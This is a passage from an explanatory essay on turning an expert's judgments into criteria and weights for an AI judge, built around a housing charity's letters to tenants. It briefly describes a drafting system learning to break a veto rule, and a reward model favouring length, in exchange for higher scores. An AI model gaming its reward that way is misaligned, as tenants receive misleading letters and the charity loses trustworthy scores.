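The gain of 0.03 was small, but 86% of the equations were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. When Goldberg fitted the equations to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate. His explanation is that boredom, tiredness and distraction make a clinician judge the same profile differently on different occasions, which can only reduce his accuracy.

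Averaging several people's ratings removes much of the same variation. The pooled ratings of all 29 psychologists correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, better than the typical equation, and an equation fitted to the pooled ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33. If the charity can have all eight volunteers grade every letter, it may not need an equation, but Goldberg argued that this is usually impractical.

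Later reviews found the same pattern in other work. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, on subjects from weather to job candidates. Judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the estimate for their equations was 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the second figure from the fitted statistics without testing it on new cases, so it is probably somewhat high. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, limited their review to 35 studies of realistic tasks and also found that equations did better overall, especially when the outcome was objective rather than an opinion or a test score. But insurance managers predicted salesmen's success better than their equations did, and polygraph interpreters were better than theirs at telling truthful answers from false ones.

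The charity's work has several features that favour a person's judgment over an equation. Karelaia and Hogarth found that equations had less of an advantage when judges had expertise and when they had to find the cues themselves instead of receiving them as a list of scores. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges found their own cues and 0.03 where they did not, which suggests that judges who found their own cues were using information the researchers had left out. An experienced adviser reading an email from a frightened tenant also has to find the cues without a list.

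The fact that an equation outpredicts a judge is not evidence that it has captured the judge's own weights if nearly any sensible weights would do the same. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes showed that even linear models with random weights could outpredict real judges, provided that each feature was coded so that higher values pointed to a better outcome. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), he gave the example of graduate admissions, where an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college correlated at 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgment.

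For the charity, this means that choosing the right features matters more than setting their weights precisely. Dawes's argument doesn't justify the rubric that had four items on tone and layout and only one on the law. It also doesn't cover a feature such as advice on later problems, which helps one tenant and distracts another.

### How well people know their own weights

If the adviser had said beforehand that immediate action and advice on later problems mattered equally to her, her statement would conflict with the equation's weights of 4 and 1. The best recent evidence on such gaps is more encouraging than Nisbett and Wilson's finding that participants often misjudged the causes of their choices.

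Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards they stated how much weight they had put on each attribute, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. When asked beforehand, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44.

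To test whether people were only inferring their weights from their own choices, the researchers showed those choices to paid observers and asked them to infer the weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers evidently knew something that the observers could not see in the choices. This is a reason for the charity to ask the adviser for her weights as well as fit an equation to her ratings.

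The study has two limitations for the charity. First, participants could see the nine attributes and were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The results therefore show that people can know how they weigh the features on a list, but not whether they could have written the list themselves. Second, accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues found nothing that predicted it, including people's own reports of how much they reflect on themselves. The charity therefore can't find out whether the adviser has insight into her standard by asking whether she thinks she does.

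Only 40% of the participants combined all the attributes in a weighted sum. The others used shortcuts, such as deciding on the most important attribute alone. Morris and colleagues argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s underrated people's self-knowledge partly because they assumed everybody used a weighted sum. The adviser has at least one rule that works differently: she won't send a letter that promises victory in court, however warm it is. A weighted sum would represent this rule as a large negative weight, which enough good features could outweigh, but she means it as a veto.

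When stated and fitted weights disagree, the charity can show her a case that separates them. On her stated view, Reply 3, which covers only later problems, is as good as Reply 5, which gives only an action for today. Her ratings put them three points apart. Seeing both, she may decide that her statement was wrong, or that she has been marking down thorough letters more than she should. (Asking people directly for weights has methods and faults of its own.)

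### Choosing between two replies

The adviser has to keep a steady scale in mind to give one letter a 6 and another a 7, but she chose Reply B over Reply A in seconds. Preference elicitation can work from such quick choices.

A comparison yields only a winner, so the analyst needs a way to turn many winners into scores. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score, s, and assumes that the chance of option i beating option j depends only on the difference between their scores:

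P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose the charity's readers choose Reply B over Reply A in 15 of 20 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so B's score is higher than A's by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The drafting system then produces Reply F, which keeps B's instructions and adds one line about repayment. Readers choose F over B in 14 of 21 comparisons, odds of 2 to 1, so F's score is 0.69 higher than B's. F's score is therefore 1.79 higher than A's, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or an 86% probability, that a reader would choose F over A, although nobody has compared the two.

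The charity can test the prediction. If readers choose F over A only half the time, one scale cannot describe what they value, perhaps because they look at directness in one pair and completeness in another. The formula also doesn't show who disagrees. B's 75% produces the same score whether every reader wavers or three-quarters of them always choose B and the rest never do. And if only the adviser chooses and picks B all 20 times, no finite difference in scores fits best, so the analyst has to add an assumption that keeps the scores within bounds.

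Scores of this kind exist only for replies that somebody has compared, and the charity needs scores for tomorrow's letters. AI developers therefore train a *reward model*, usually a language model altered to output a single number, r, for a reply to a given message. For each recorded choice, training reduces this loss:

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^−(r_winner − r_loser))]

If the model scores B above A by 0.3, it gives the adviser's choice a probability of 57%, and the loss is 0.55. Training adjusts the model's weights to widen the gap. At a gap of 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is only 0.13, so that pair has much less influence on further training. The pairs with the most influence are those the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

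If r were a weighted sum of T, L and F, this would be policy capturing with choices in place of ratings. A reward model instead learns its own features during training. These may include qualities that nobody at the charity thought to code, but nobody can read them directly, as they can the term "4T". If longer replies usually won the comparisons, the model may have learned to reward length, and the charity would have to run tests to find out.

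### Which pair to show next

The adviser has little time, and the charity would learn nothing from many of the possible comparisons. An analyst can choose the next pair by calculating how much information to expect from the adviser's answer.

Suppose the charity has three hypotheses about how she trades directness against completeness. It gives a probability of 0.4 to "always the direct reply", 0.2 to "always the complete reply" and 0.4 to "the direct reply, unless the tenant has a hearing date". It also assumes that her answer contradicts the true hypothesis one time in ten, whichever hypothesis that is. The uncertainty of her answer, in bits, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability that she picks the first reply. The expected information is this uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew which hypothesis was true.

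| Pair | Probability of choosing the first reply | Uncertainty of the answer | Uncertainty if the hypothesis were known | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or complete, no hearing date | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Direct or complete, hearing next week | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Two nearly identical replies | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The charity should ask about the tenant with the hearing. If the adviser picks the complete reply, the probability that her preference depends on the hearing date rises from 0.4 to 0.62, and the pair without a hearing becomes the natural next question. In the bottom row, the replies are nearly identical, so the adviser is equally likely to choose either one under every hypothesis. Her choice therefore can't favour any hypothesis, which is why an analyst should not simply look for the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict.

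This calculation can only distinguish between hypotheses that someone has written down. None of the three hypotheses concerns where the deadline appears in the letter, so no pair will score highly for testing that, however much it matters to her.

Open-ended questions are one way around this. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model question people in ordinary language or invent borderline cases for them to judge, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). A model then used the conversation to predict the person's decisions on new cases, in tasks such as recommending articles and deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. These predictions were often better than those based on instructions that people had written unaided. Having a model ask the questions was new at the time. Later work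 has focused more on what to turn the answers into, and whether the result matches verdicts the person has already given.

### From recorded choices back to written criteria

A reward model may predict the adviser's choices well and still not help a volunteer understand why a letter failed. Several recent methods therefore derive written criteria from preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, looks for a short list of principles that a language model can use to reconstruct a set of recorded choices. A model first proposes principles that might explain each choice. The method then groups similar proposals, tests how often a model following each principle makes the recorded choice, and keeps the principles that do best. *Auto-Rubric* likewise derives general criteria from preference pairs and checks them against the recorded choices.

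The charity could try this with 100 of the adviser's comparisons, using 60 to generate criteria and the other 40 to test them. Suppose one proposed criterion is "tells the tenant what to do today". The two letters differ on it in 30 of the test pairs, and it matches the adviser's choice in 25 of those, or 83%. Another is "gives a fuller explanation", which in practice favours the longer letter. It applies to all 40 pairs and matches her choice in 26, or 65%. Both do better than chance, but the second may do so only because the letters she preferred happened to be longer, and a rubric that included it would reward padding. The charity could check this by padding a few letters and asking her to choose again.

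More than one list of criteria will usually fit the same choices. A model that proposes reasons for the adviser's preferences is inferring what would plausibly explain them, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do with their own. The test on withheld pairs rules out reasons that don't predict her choices, but it can't be used to distinguish her actual reason from another that always accompanies it.

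Collecting reasons along with verdicts narrows the range of standards that could explain the verdicts. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this for an AI system that rewords people's questions before searching a collection of documents. Experts graded about 100 rewordings from 0 to 2 on whether the documents each one retrieved answered the question. The sample deliberately included successes and failures, and rewordings that changed the question as well as ones that merely copied it. The experts explained their grades by saying whether the rewording kept the person's meaning, kept the important names and dates, made the question more specific, and was well formed. These became four weighted criteria for an AI judge. Before relying on them, the team compared the judge's scores with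 held-back expert grades and checked that strong rewordings ranked above weak ones.

This is a good model for the charity, because a criterion has to fit both the expert's explanations and her grades. Its weakness is that the explanations all covered the same four qualities, so she might have had no place to mention a fifth. Adding one open question at the end of the form ("Was there anything else?") would take very little effort.

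Some methods leave the expert out. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares pairs of responses and writes new criteria while another model is being trained. The paper reports that models identified criteria more easily from two responses than from one, as Kelly's method would predict for people. A charity could use such a model to suggest criteria missing from its rubric, but the suggestions would reflect the model's standard for a good letter until the adviser had accepted them.

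### Copied biases

An equation fitted to the adviser's judgments will reproduce whatever the adviser does consistently, including mistakes. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. Pooling the volunteers' ratings does not remove a shared error, since it cancels only the errors on which they differ. Suppose everyone at the charity gives slightly lower marks to replies in plain, slightly awkward English, the kind second-language volunteers write. The equation will mark those replies down every time, and so will an AI judge that follows it.

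The usual reply is that a bias with a number attached is easier to challenge than one in somebody's head, but this holds only if somebody has coded the relevant feature. If the analyst codes awkward phrasing and finds a weight of −1.5, the adviser can see the figure and say it should be zero. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used a fitted model as a diagnostic in this way. They trained an algorithm to predict judges' bail decisions instead of defendants' behavior, and concluded that a key problem was that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal. A reward model has no such weights to inspect. Even when there is a weight, setting it to zero may not remove the bias if sentence length or vocabulary can stand in for awkward phrasing.

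Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) report that showing people the weights that describe their own policy has also proved useful in negotiation and in resolving disputes. They consider it much more effective than telling people the outcomes of their judgments when the task is complex. Karelaia and Hogarth found that information about the task itself made judges more accurate, but found no evidence that showing them their weights did. These findings are consistent if the weights show how two people differ but not which of them is right. When the volunteers split over the letter to the man with eight months' arrears, their weights might have shown that half of them prized candour and the rest comfort, and the adviser could have ruled on that directly.

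### Features that nobody coded

The equations for the Irish doctors accounted for 78% of the variance in their judgments of severity and 71% in their judgments of future risk. The unexplained variance could be inconsistency, or it could reflect the most valuable part of the standard. For example, the adviser's suspicion of a "receipt" that the tenant had to sign before getting any money would fall into the error term of any equation built from T, L and F.

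An analyst can tell these explanations apart by having the adviser rate some of the letters again after a few weeks, without seeing her earlier marks. Suppose the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.90. By the limit from classical test theory that applied to the rifle tests, even a perfect account of her standard could then correlate with one set of her ratings at no more than √0.90, or about 0.95. If the equation's predictions correlate with her ratings at only 0.70, inconsistency cannot explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.95. She is consistently responding to something the features leave out, or combining the features in a way the equation does not allow. The charity should interview her about the letters with the largest errors, because her answers may suggest another feature to code.

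### Preferences that form in the asking

The most basic objection is that there may be no settled preference to infer. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began around 1970, people considered two bets of similar value, one offering a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but asked for more money to part with the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. If each bet had a fixed value for them, the two answers would agree. A common explanation is that stating a price draws attention to the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money. Tversky, summarising a large body of such evidence, noted that strategically equivalent ways of eliciting a preference produce systematically different responses, which conflicts with the classical theory of choice.

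The charity could run into this as soon as it combines its methods. When the adviser compares two drafts, she may go by the quality she thinks is most important, because that makes the choice easy to defend. When she marks one draft out of 10, a missing repayment plan may count against it more than it would in a comparison. The weight inferred for advice on later problems would then be higher from her ratings than from her choices, and neither figure would be a mistake.

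Some parts of her standard hold however the question is asked; for example, she will reject any letter that gets the law wrong. Her answers are more likely to reverse when the options are close and the trade-off is unfamiliar, as with the translations she had never had to rank. The charity can find these reversals by asking about the same letters in both formats and with the order reversed. If her answers agree, it can write the criterion down with some confidence. More data won't show which of two conflicting answers is the true one, so she should see both and decide, and the charity should record that she made a decision there. For everything else, it makes sense to ask in the format the AI judge will use, such as collecting verdicts on single letters if the judge will pass or fail letters one at a time.

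Each method of eliciting a standard has weaknesses that another can partly make up for, so a charity with time for two methods should choose two with different weaknesses.

| Method | What the principal supplies | What comes out | Can people inspect it? | Typical deficiency | Typical contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical incidents | Reports of specific letters that helped or harmed a tenant | Written criteria, with examples at points on a scale | Yes, down to the case behind each criterion | Ordinary letters, and dangers that never led to an incident | Memorable cases, and views that all the reporters share |
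| Interviews | Answers about particular cases, and comparisons between them | Cues, reasons and contrasts in the expert's own words | Yes, but a stated reason may not be the real one | Steps the expert takes without noticing | Plausible reasons invented afterwards or suggested by the interviewer |
| Policy capturing | Ratings of many cases that an analyst has scored on chosen features | A weight for each feature | Yes, as numbers | Uncoded features, vetoes and combinations | The judge's consistent biases, and features that accompany the ones that matter |
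| Preference elicitation | Choices between pairs, or answers to selected questions | Scores or a reward model, and written criteria after a further step | Hardly, until someone turns the choices into criteria | Differences that no pair or question brought up | Length and other companions of the winning replies, and effects of how the question was put |

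## Setting trade-offs when criteria or principals conflict

Whichever of these methods the charity uses, the resulting list of criteria alone will not determine which letter is better in many pairs. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. People who share the decision may also want different trade-offs.

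### The range of possible score differences

Suppose the adviser scores the two original drafts from 0 to 10 on four criteria.

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal accuracy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Action for today | 2 | 9 | +7 |
| Tenant's own facts | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| Later problems | 9 | 3 | −6 |

If the four weights add up to 1, Reply B's lead is

D = 0w₁ + 7w₂ + 5w₃ − 6w₄

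The charity has not settled the weights, but everyone agrees that each should lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Reply B does best when action for today has a weight of 0.5, the tenant's own facts 0.3 and the others 0.1 each. B's lead over A, D, is then 3.5 + 1.5 − 0.6 = 4.4. Reply A does best when later problems have a weight of 0.5, accuracy 0.3 and the others 0.1 each, so D is 0.7 + 0.5 − 3 = −1.8. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan and colleagues propose that a rubric supports a winner only if the whole range of D lies on one side of zero. Here D ranges from −1.8 to 4.4, so neither reply wins.

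The charity doesn't need exact weights to choose a reply. Suppose the adviser adds that, for a tenant with no hearing date, action for today should count at least as much as later problems. The lowest possible value of D is then 0.7, so Reply B wins under every permitted weighting. For a tenant with a hearing next week, she might say that later problems should count at least twice as much as action for today. If the scores stayed the same, D could still range from −1.8 to 2.0, because a large weight on the tenant's own facts would favour Reply B. She would have to limit that weight too.

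Each added rule decides more cases, but less reliably. Pan and colleagues measured this with HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four criteria and chose an overall winner. In 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, one model was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In another 2.5%, the criteria conflicted, but one model came out ahead however they were weighted, as long as each weight was between 0.2 and 0.4. Excluding ties, the rule's result differed from the person's overall choice in 3.9% of these comparisons, compared with 0.9% of those without a conflict.

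AI judges often make their own trade-offs. In Pan and colleagues' TradeoffBench tests, both GPT-6.1-sol and the six models without extended reasoning did this. Some of the six models' winners depended only on the order of the responses. In 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, the worst performer, GLM-4-9B, changed its winner when the responses were swapped because it chose the same position both times.

The choices that stayed the same after a swap all followed the forbidden majority rule, which is the same as weighting every criterion equally when the criteria are pass-or-fail. Equal weighting is reasonable, but the charity should decide whether to use it.

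### Asking about swings instead of importance

In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) object to setting weights by asking the adviser how important each criterion is, because the question is inadequately defined. A weight multiplies a score, so its effect depends on what the top and bottom of the scale represent.

Suppose the worst legal mistake the drafting system ever makes is to misname a form. On legal accuracy, the charity scores that mistake 0 and a flawless letter 10. When asked how important each criterion is, the adviser gives 50 points out of 100 to legal accuracy, 30 to action for today and 20 to later problems. Two letters are equally good on later problems. The first misnames a form but tells the tenant exactly what to do today, so it gets 0.3 × 10, or 3 points, from the other two criteria. The second is legally flawless but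 gives the tenant nothing to do today, so it gets 0.5 × 10, or 5 points. The second letter therefore scores higher, although the adviser would send the first without hesitation.

In *swing weighting*, she imagines a letter at the bottom of every scale and says which criterion she would raise to the top first. She picks action for today, and the charity gives that swing 100 points. She values raising later problems from bottom to top at 40 points, and correcting the name of the form at 20. Dividing each by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The letter with the misnamed form now gets 6.25 points and the other gets 1.25.

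If the range changes, the weights have to change too. Suppose a new drafting system sometimes gets the law backwards, and avoiding that is worth 500 points to her. The weights become 0.78 (500/640) for legal accuracy, 0.16 for action for today and 0.06 for later problems. Misnaming a form loses only 20 of the 500 points, so a letter with that mistake should score 9.6 for accuracy. This keeps her trade-off between the form and the instruction the same as before. If she scored the mistake 8 because it sounds fairly minor, she would reintroduce the unequal steps of scale unit bias.

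People tend to adjust their weights too little for the range of each criterion. In both experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range at all, and swing weights responded less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also reports too little adjustment, but with a smaller bias in weights estimated by regression than in directly stated ratios. The charity could therefore check the adviser's swing weights against the regression weights from policy capturing.

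Parnell and Trainor noticed that students said they understood swing weights but then went back to rating importance. Their remedy is a grid with importance across the top and the range of variation down the side. People place each criterion in a cell and then choose any weights, provided that a criterion outweighs any other that is lower in importance or range and no higher in the other. The grid also records why a weight is large, which will help when somebody at the charity challenges it.

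### Pricing the criteria, or weighting them equally

Brogden and Taylor, who identified the four criterion biases, wanted to convert every part of a criterion into dollars where possible. Dailey (1990) explains in *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development* that this is attractive because money provides a common unit with equal steps, and each part's price determines its weight.

This would work for some of the charity's criteria. Say a misnamed form costs £4 of staff time to correct. If one omitted deadline in 50 leads to a missed hearing and £2,000 of emergency housing, omitting a deadline costs £40 on average and should count ten times as much. But Dailey reports the standard objection that many measures of success have no money value, and nobody at the charity can price the sleepless night of the man with eight months' arrears. Also, the council would pay for the emergency housing,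 not the charity, so somebody has to decide whose costs count before adding them up.

Giving every criterion the same weight takes much less work. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes reports that an equally weighted sum predicted the outcome better than the average judge in all five studies he compared, and better than the average equation fitted to a judge's own ratings. The scores must first be on a common scale, or the criterion with the widest spread dominates the total.

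Equal weights do well partly because moderate changes in weights often make little difference. If X and Y are uncorrelated criteria with the same spread, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, although they reverse which criterion matters more. Dawes warned that this holds only if the criteria are not negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of ρ, the two sums correlate at

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

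This is 0.93 when ρ is 0.5, 0.50 when ρ is −0.5, and zero when ρ is −0.8. In the adviser's five sample letters, urgent instructions and coverage of later problems were close to opposites, so the weights on those two criteria matter a great deal. Equal weighting would be a substantive choice that the charity ought to defend.

In Dawes's best-known case, the principals could not agree. The Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one in 1974, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, then had the experts rate each bullet on the three criteria that emerged: stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers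 weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the standard one, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

Equal weights were less neutral than they sound, because the experts' ratings of injury and of danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Together, those two dimensions gave two-thirds of the weight to what was nearly a single concern. Still, the chosen bullet was better than the old one on every dimension, so no set of weights could have favoured keeping the old one. Much of the benefit came from separating what a bullet should do from what each bullet did. The charity can do the same by having its staff settle the weights before anyone sees which drafting system those weights favour.

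### Minimums that no other merit can offset

A weighted sum can let through a letter that promises victory in court, even though the adviser would always veto such a letter. Suppose "makes no promise about the result" is worth 0.3 of the total. A letter that breaks this rule but is otherwise perfect scores 7 out of 10. A cautious letter that scores 5 on everything else gets 3 points for following the rule and 3.5 for the rest, so it loses with 6.5. A drafting system trained on such scores could learn to break the rule routinely in exchange for higher scores on other items.

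Giving the item a larger weight is a poor remedy, because it would need more than half of the total weight to outweigh any combination of other merits, and two such items could not both have that much. Pan and colleagues note that vetoes need separate rules. The charity can set a minimum and apply it before adding up the scores, a method psychologists call multiple cutoffs. The benchmark that gives zero to any response failing a mandatory criterion does the same.

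Minimums have a drawback too, because one wrong failure on any of them is enough to get a sound letter rejected. If the AI judge wrongly fails 3% of sound letters on each of ten minimums, and these errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, of the sound letters. The charity should have few minimums, choose ones that a judge can check reliably, and send failed letters to the adviser instead of discarding them.

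Pan and colleagues used HUMAINE to test a compromise between giving a criterion a veto and giving it an ordinary weight. They let the weight on trust, ethics and safety go as high as 0.55 and capped each of the other three criteria at 0.40. An answer that was better on three criteria and worse on one could still win, unless it was worse on safety, in which case the rule deferred. This version settled 0.78 percentage points fewer comparisons than the rule that treated all four criteria alike, and made 210 errors instead of 224. The charity could treat "honesty about prospects" this way, since it wants the adviser to look at a letter that is strong on everything else but evasive about a hopeless case.

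### One score or several

With weights and minimums in place, the charity could give each letter a single mark, but psychologists have long disagreed about whether to combine criteria at all. Dailey traces the dispute to 1944, when Herbert Toops insisted that test builders needed one general success score for each person. Opponents replied that adding unrelated qualities together produces a meaningless total. Raymond Cattell argued that ten men and two bottles of beer are not equivalent to two men and ten bottles, though both add up to twelve.

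By Dailey's account, Frank Schmidt and Leon Kaplan (1971) showed that supporters of a composite score saw the criterion as a person's economic worth and wanted to make a decision, while those who preferred separate scores wanted to understand behaviour. Schmidt and Kaplan pointed out that anyone who keeps the scores apart and then hires somebody has combined them anyway, using private weights that may vary from one decision to the next. They recommended using a weighted composite for practical decisions, even when its parts are unrelated, and analysing each part separately to understand behaviour.

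I think this is right for the charity. A letter either goes out or doesn't, so the charity has to combine the criteria into one decision, preferably by a rule that people can inspect. The volunteer who wrote the letter needs the separate scores, because she can't tell from a "6.5" that she forgot the deadline.

The composite can still mislead if its name covers more than its formula measures. Dailey collected five measures of the work of 157 bank tellers, including cash shortages and customer complaints, and combined them using four sets of weights. The resulting composites differed statistically and in what they represented, although each could have been labelled "overall performance". The method of combination also matters, as Kujawski illustrates in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* with the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, because widely used methods can rank the same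 alternatives differently using the same information.

Separate scores are useful only if each criterion is judged independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its AI judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests, to keep an overall impression from influencing every score. The charity could do the same and use ordinary software to add up the scores, so that a preference for one letter can't affect how they are combined.

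### Three principals and two replies

So far the adviser has set every trade-off, but she may not be the only principal. Suppose the charity's solicitor and its debt worker also help set the trade-offs. All three accept the scores for Replies A and B but propose different weights.

| Principal | Legal accuracy | Action for today | Tenant's own facts | Later problems | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
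| Adviser | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +3.2 |
| Solicitor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Debt worker | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Average of the three | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.30 | +0.5 |

Reply B scores higher on the average weights, although two of the three people prefer Reply A. A vote would select Reply A, but it wouldn't reflect how strongly the adviser disagrees. Neither result is a neutral summary of what the three want, so by choosing a method the charity would also be choosing a reply.

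Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure for such groups. Each person divides 100 points among the criteria, based on both their importance and their range, and the people with the most unusual answers explain them. The group votes again until it agrees on the order of the criteria, then repeats the process for the sizes of the weights. If disagreement remains, the analyst records it and checks whether it would change the decision. Often it wouldn't. It does in this case, but if Reply B had also covered the arrears well, all three people might have preferred it without having to settle their disagreement.

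Agreeing on weights would not be enough if the three people scored the letters differently. Pan and colleagues tested this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. They applied the TradeoffBench rule, which names no winner when criteria conflict. When they used a person's own criterion scores, the rule contradicted that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 comparisons, or 0.6%. When they substituted the average scores of the other three people, the rule contradicted it in 780, or 28.8%. Contradictions rose by a similar amount when they used just one other person's scores on a slightly smaller set, so averaging did not cause the increase.

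Some of that gap may be a halo effect. A person who already prefers one answer may mark it up on all three criteria, which would make her own scores fit her choice unusually well. Even so, the charity should expect the solicitor and the adviser to judge the same letter differently. An AI judge's scores can differ from theirs too. GPT-6.1-sol was given a rule to defer when criteria conflicted, and was tested on 23 MultiPref pairs where all four people had recorded the same conflict. It named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers. Each time, this was consistent with the rule, because its own scores showed no conflict.

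### Averaging, separate rubrics and referral

Averaging works best for comparing whole systems. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons in which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these comparisons, but their labels ranked the six AI models in the same order because most of the differences cancelled out. Jha calculated, however, that with ten models there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places. Averaging also can't resolve a disagreement about a single case, such as one letter to a tenant, because there are no other cases to offset it.

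Averages also hide disagreement. Eight volunteers rated the letter to the man with eight months' arrears, and their average was 6, though none of them gave it a 6. Even specialists often disagree, as the two experts in MultiPref did on 50.1% of all comparisons. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) studies disagreement between experts in its own right, following earlier work that showed how majority voting can erase important differences between raters.

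A pooled label can also make an AI judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three tests of AI judges in software engineering. In one, six people had rated programmers' descriptions of their code changes on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed by two points or more on 45% to 50% of the items. On such items, an AI judge can seem better than a human because researchers compare the judge with the panel's median, which smooths out individual quirks, but compare the humans with one another. When the paper compared each human with the median of the others, the best AI judges from all three original studies fell below the human standard overall.

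If the principals have good reasons to differ, the charity can give them separate rubrics. The solicitor's weights could apply once a tenant has a court date, the debt worker's to letters about arrears, and the adviser's to everything else. This suits people with authority over different kinds of work, but it does not help when a tenant has both arrears and a court date. It also requires reliable weights for each person. Pan and colleagues tried to infer these for 80 MultiPref raters from at most four of each rater's past choices between conflicting answers. They found weights that fitted the choices of 78 raters. The personal weights settled another 2.3% of comparisons, but excluding ties they got 16 of 106 (15%) wrong, compared with 0.7% where there was no conflict. Doubling the limit to eight choices did not help, and no weights could then fit the choices of four raters. A charity that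 wants separate rubrics will need more than a handful of comparisons from each person.

There is better evidence for sending conflicts to people. In HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues used a rule that settled most comparisons with equal weights, then flagged the 8.3% of its verdicts that would change under some set of weights between 0.2 and 0.4. The flagged cases contained 54% of the rule's errors about which side won. If a similar share were flagged at 30 letters a week, the adviser would have two or three to read. However, the study did not measure whether human reviewers would correct the errors. When the researchers also counted naming a winner where the person saw a tie as an error, statistical models trained to predict mistakes chose better cases for review than the weight check did.

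The charity might also refer letters on which its own people would probably disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. When an AI judge gave two-way verdicts, its agreement with the most common human label was 0.80 where three or four people had chosen that label and 0.755 where only two had. The difference is in the expected direction but small, so human disagreement is at best a rough guide to where a judge will go wrong. It is still a good reason to refer a letter, because a judge's verdict cannot represent all the principals when they disagree.

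Those disagreements are hard to predict. Jha found that the crowd and the experts differed about as often when the two AI models being compared were far apart in quality as when they were close, so the charity should not use a narrow gap between two scores as its only test for referral. It should also list the kinds of letter that have divided its staff, beginning with bad news for tenants who have no defence, and name the person who will rule on each kind. The charity has reason not to leave those rulings to the model, because all three AI judges in Jha's study agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

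## Wording criteria so that an AI judge applies them as intended

When the adviser rules on a hard case, the volunteers hear her reasons and can ask what she means. The AI judge gets only the sentence that somebody writes down afterwards. After the dispute over the man with eight months' arrears, that sentence was, "If the facts make it likely that the tenant will lose, the reply says so, gives one step to take that day, and offers a time to talk to an adviser." A volunteer who had heard the discussion could follow this criterion, but it leaves open several points that a model would have to settle. The charity should rewrite the criterion to settle as many of those points as it can.

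### Rewriting the criterion on bad news

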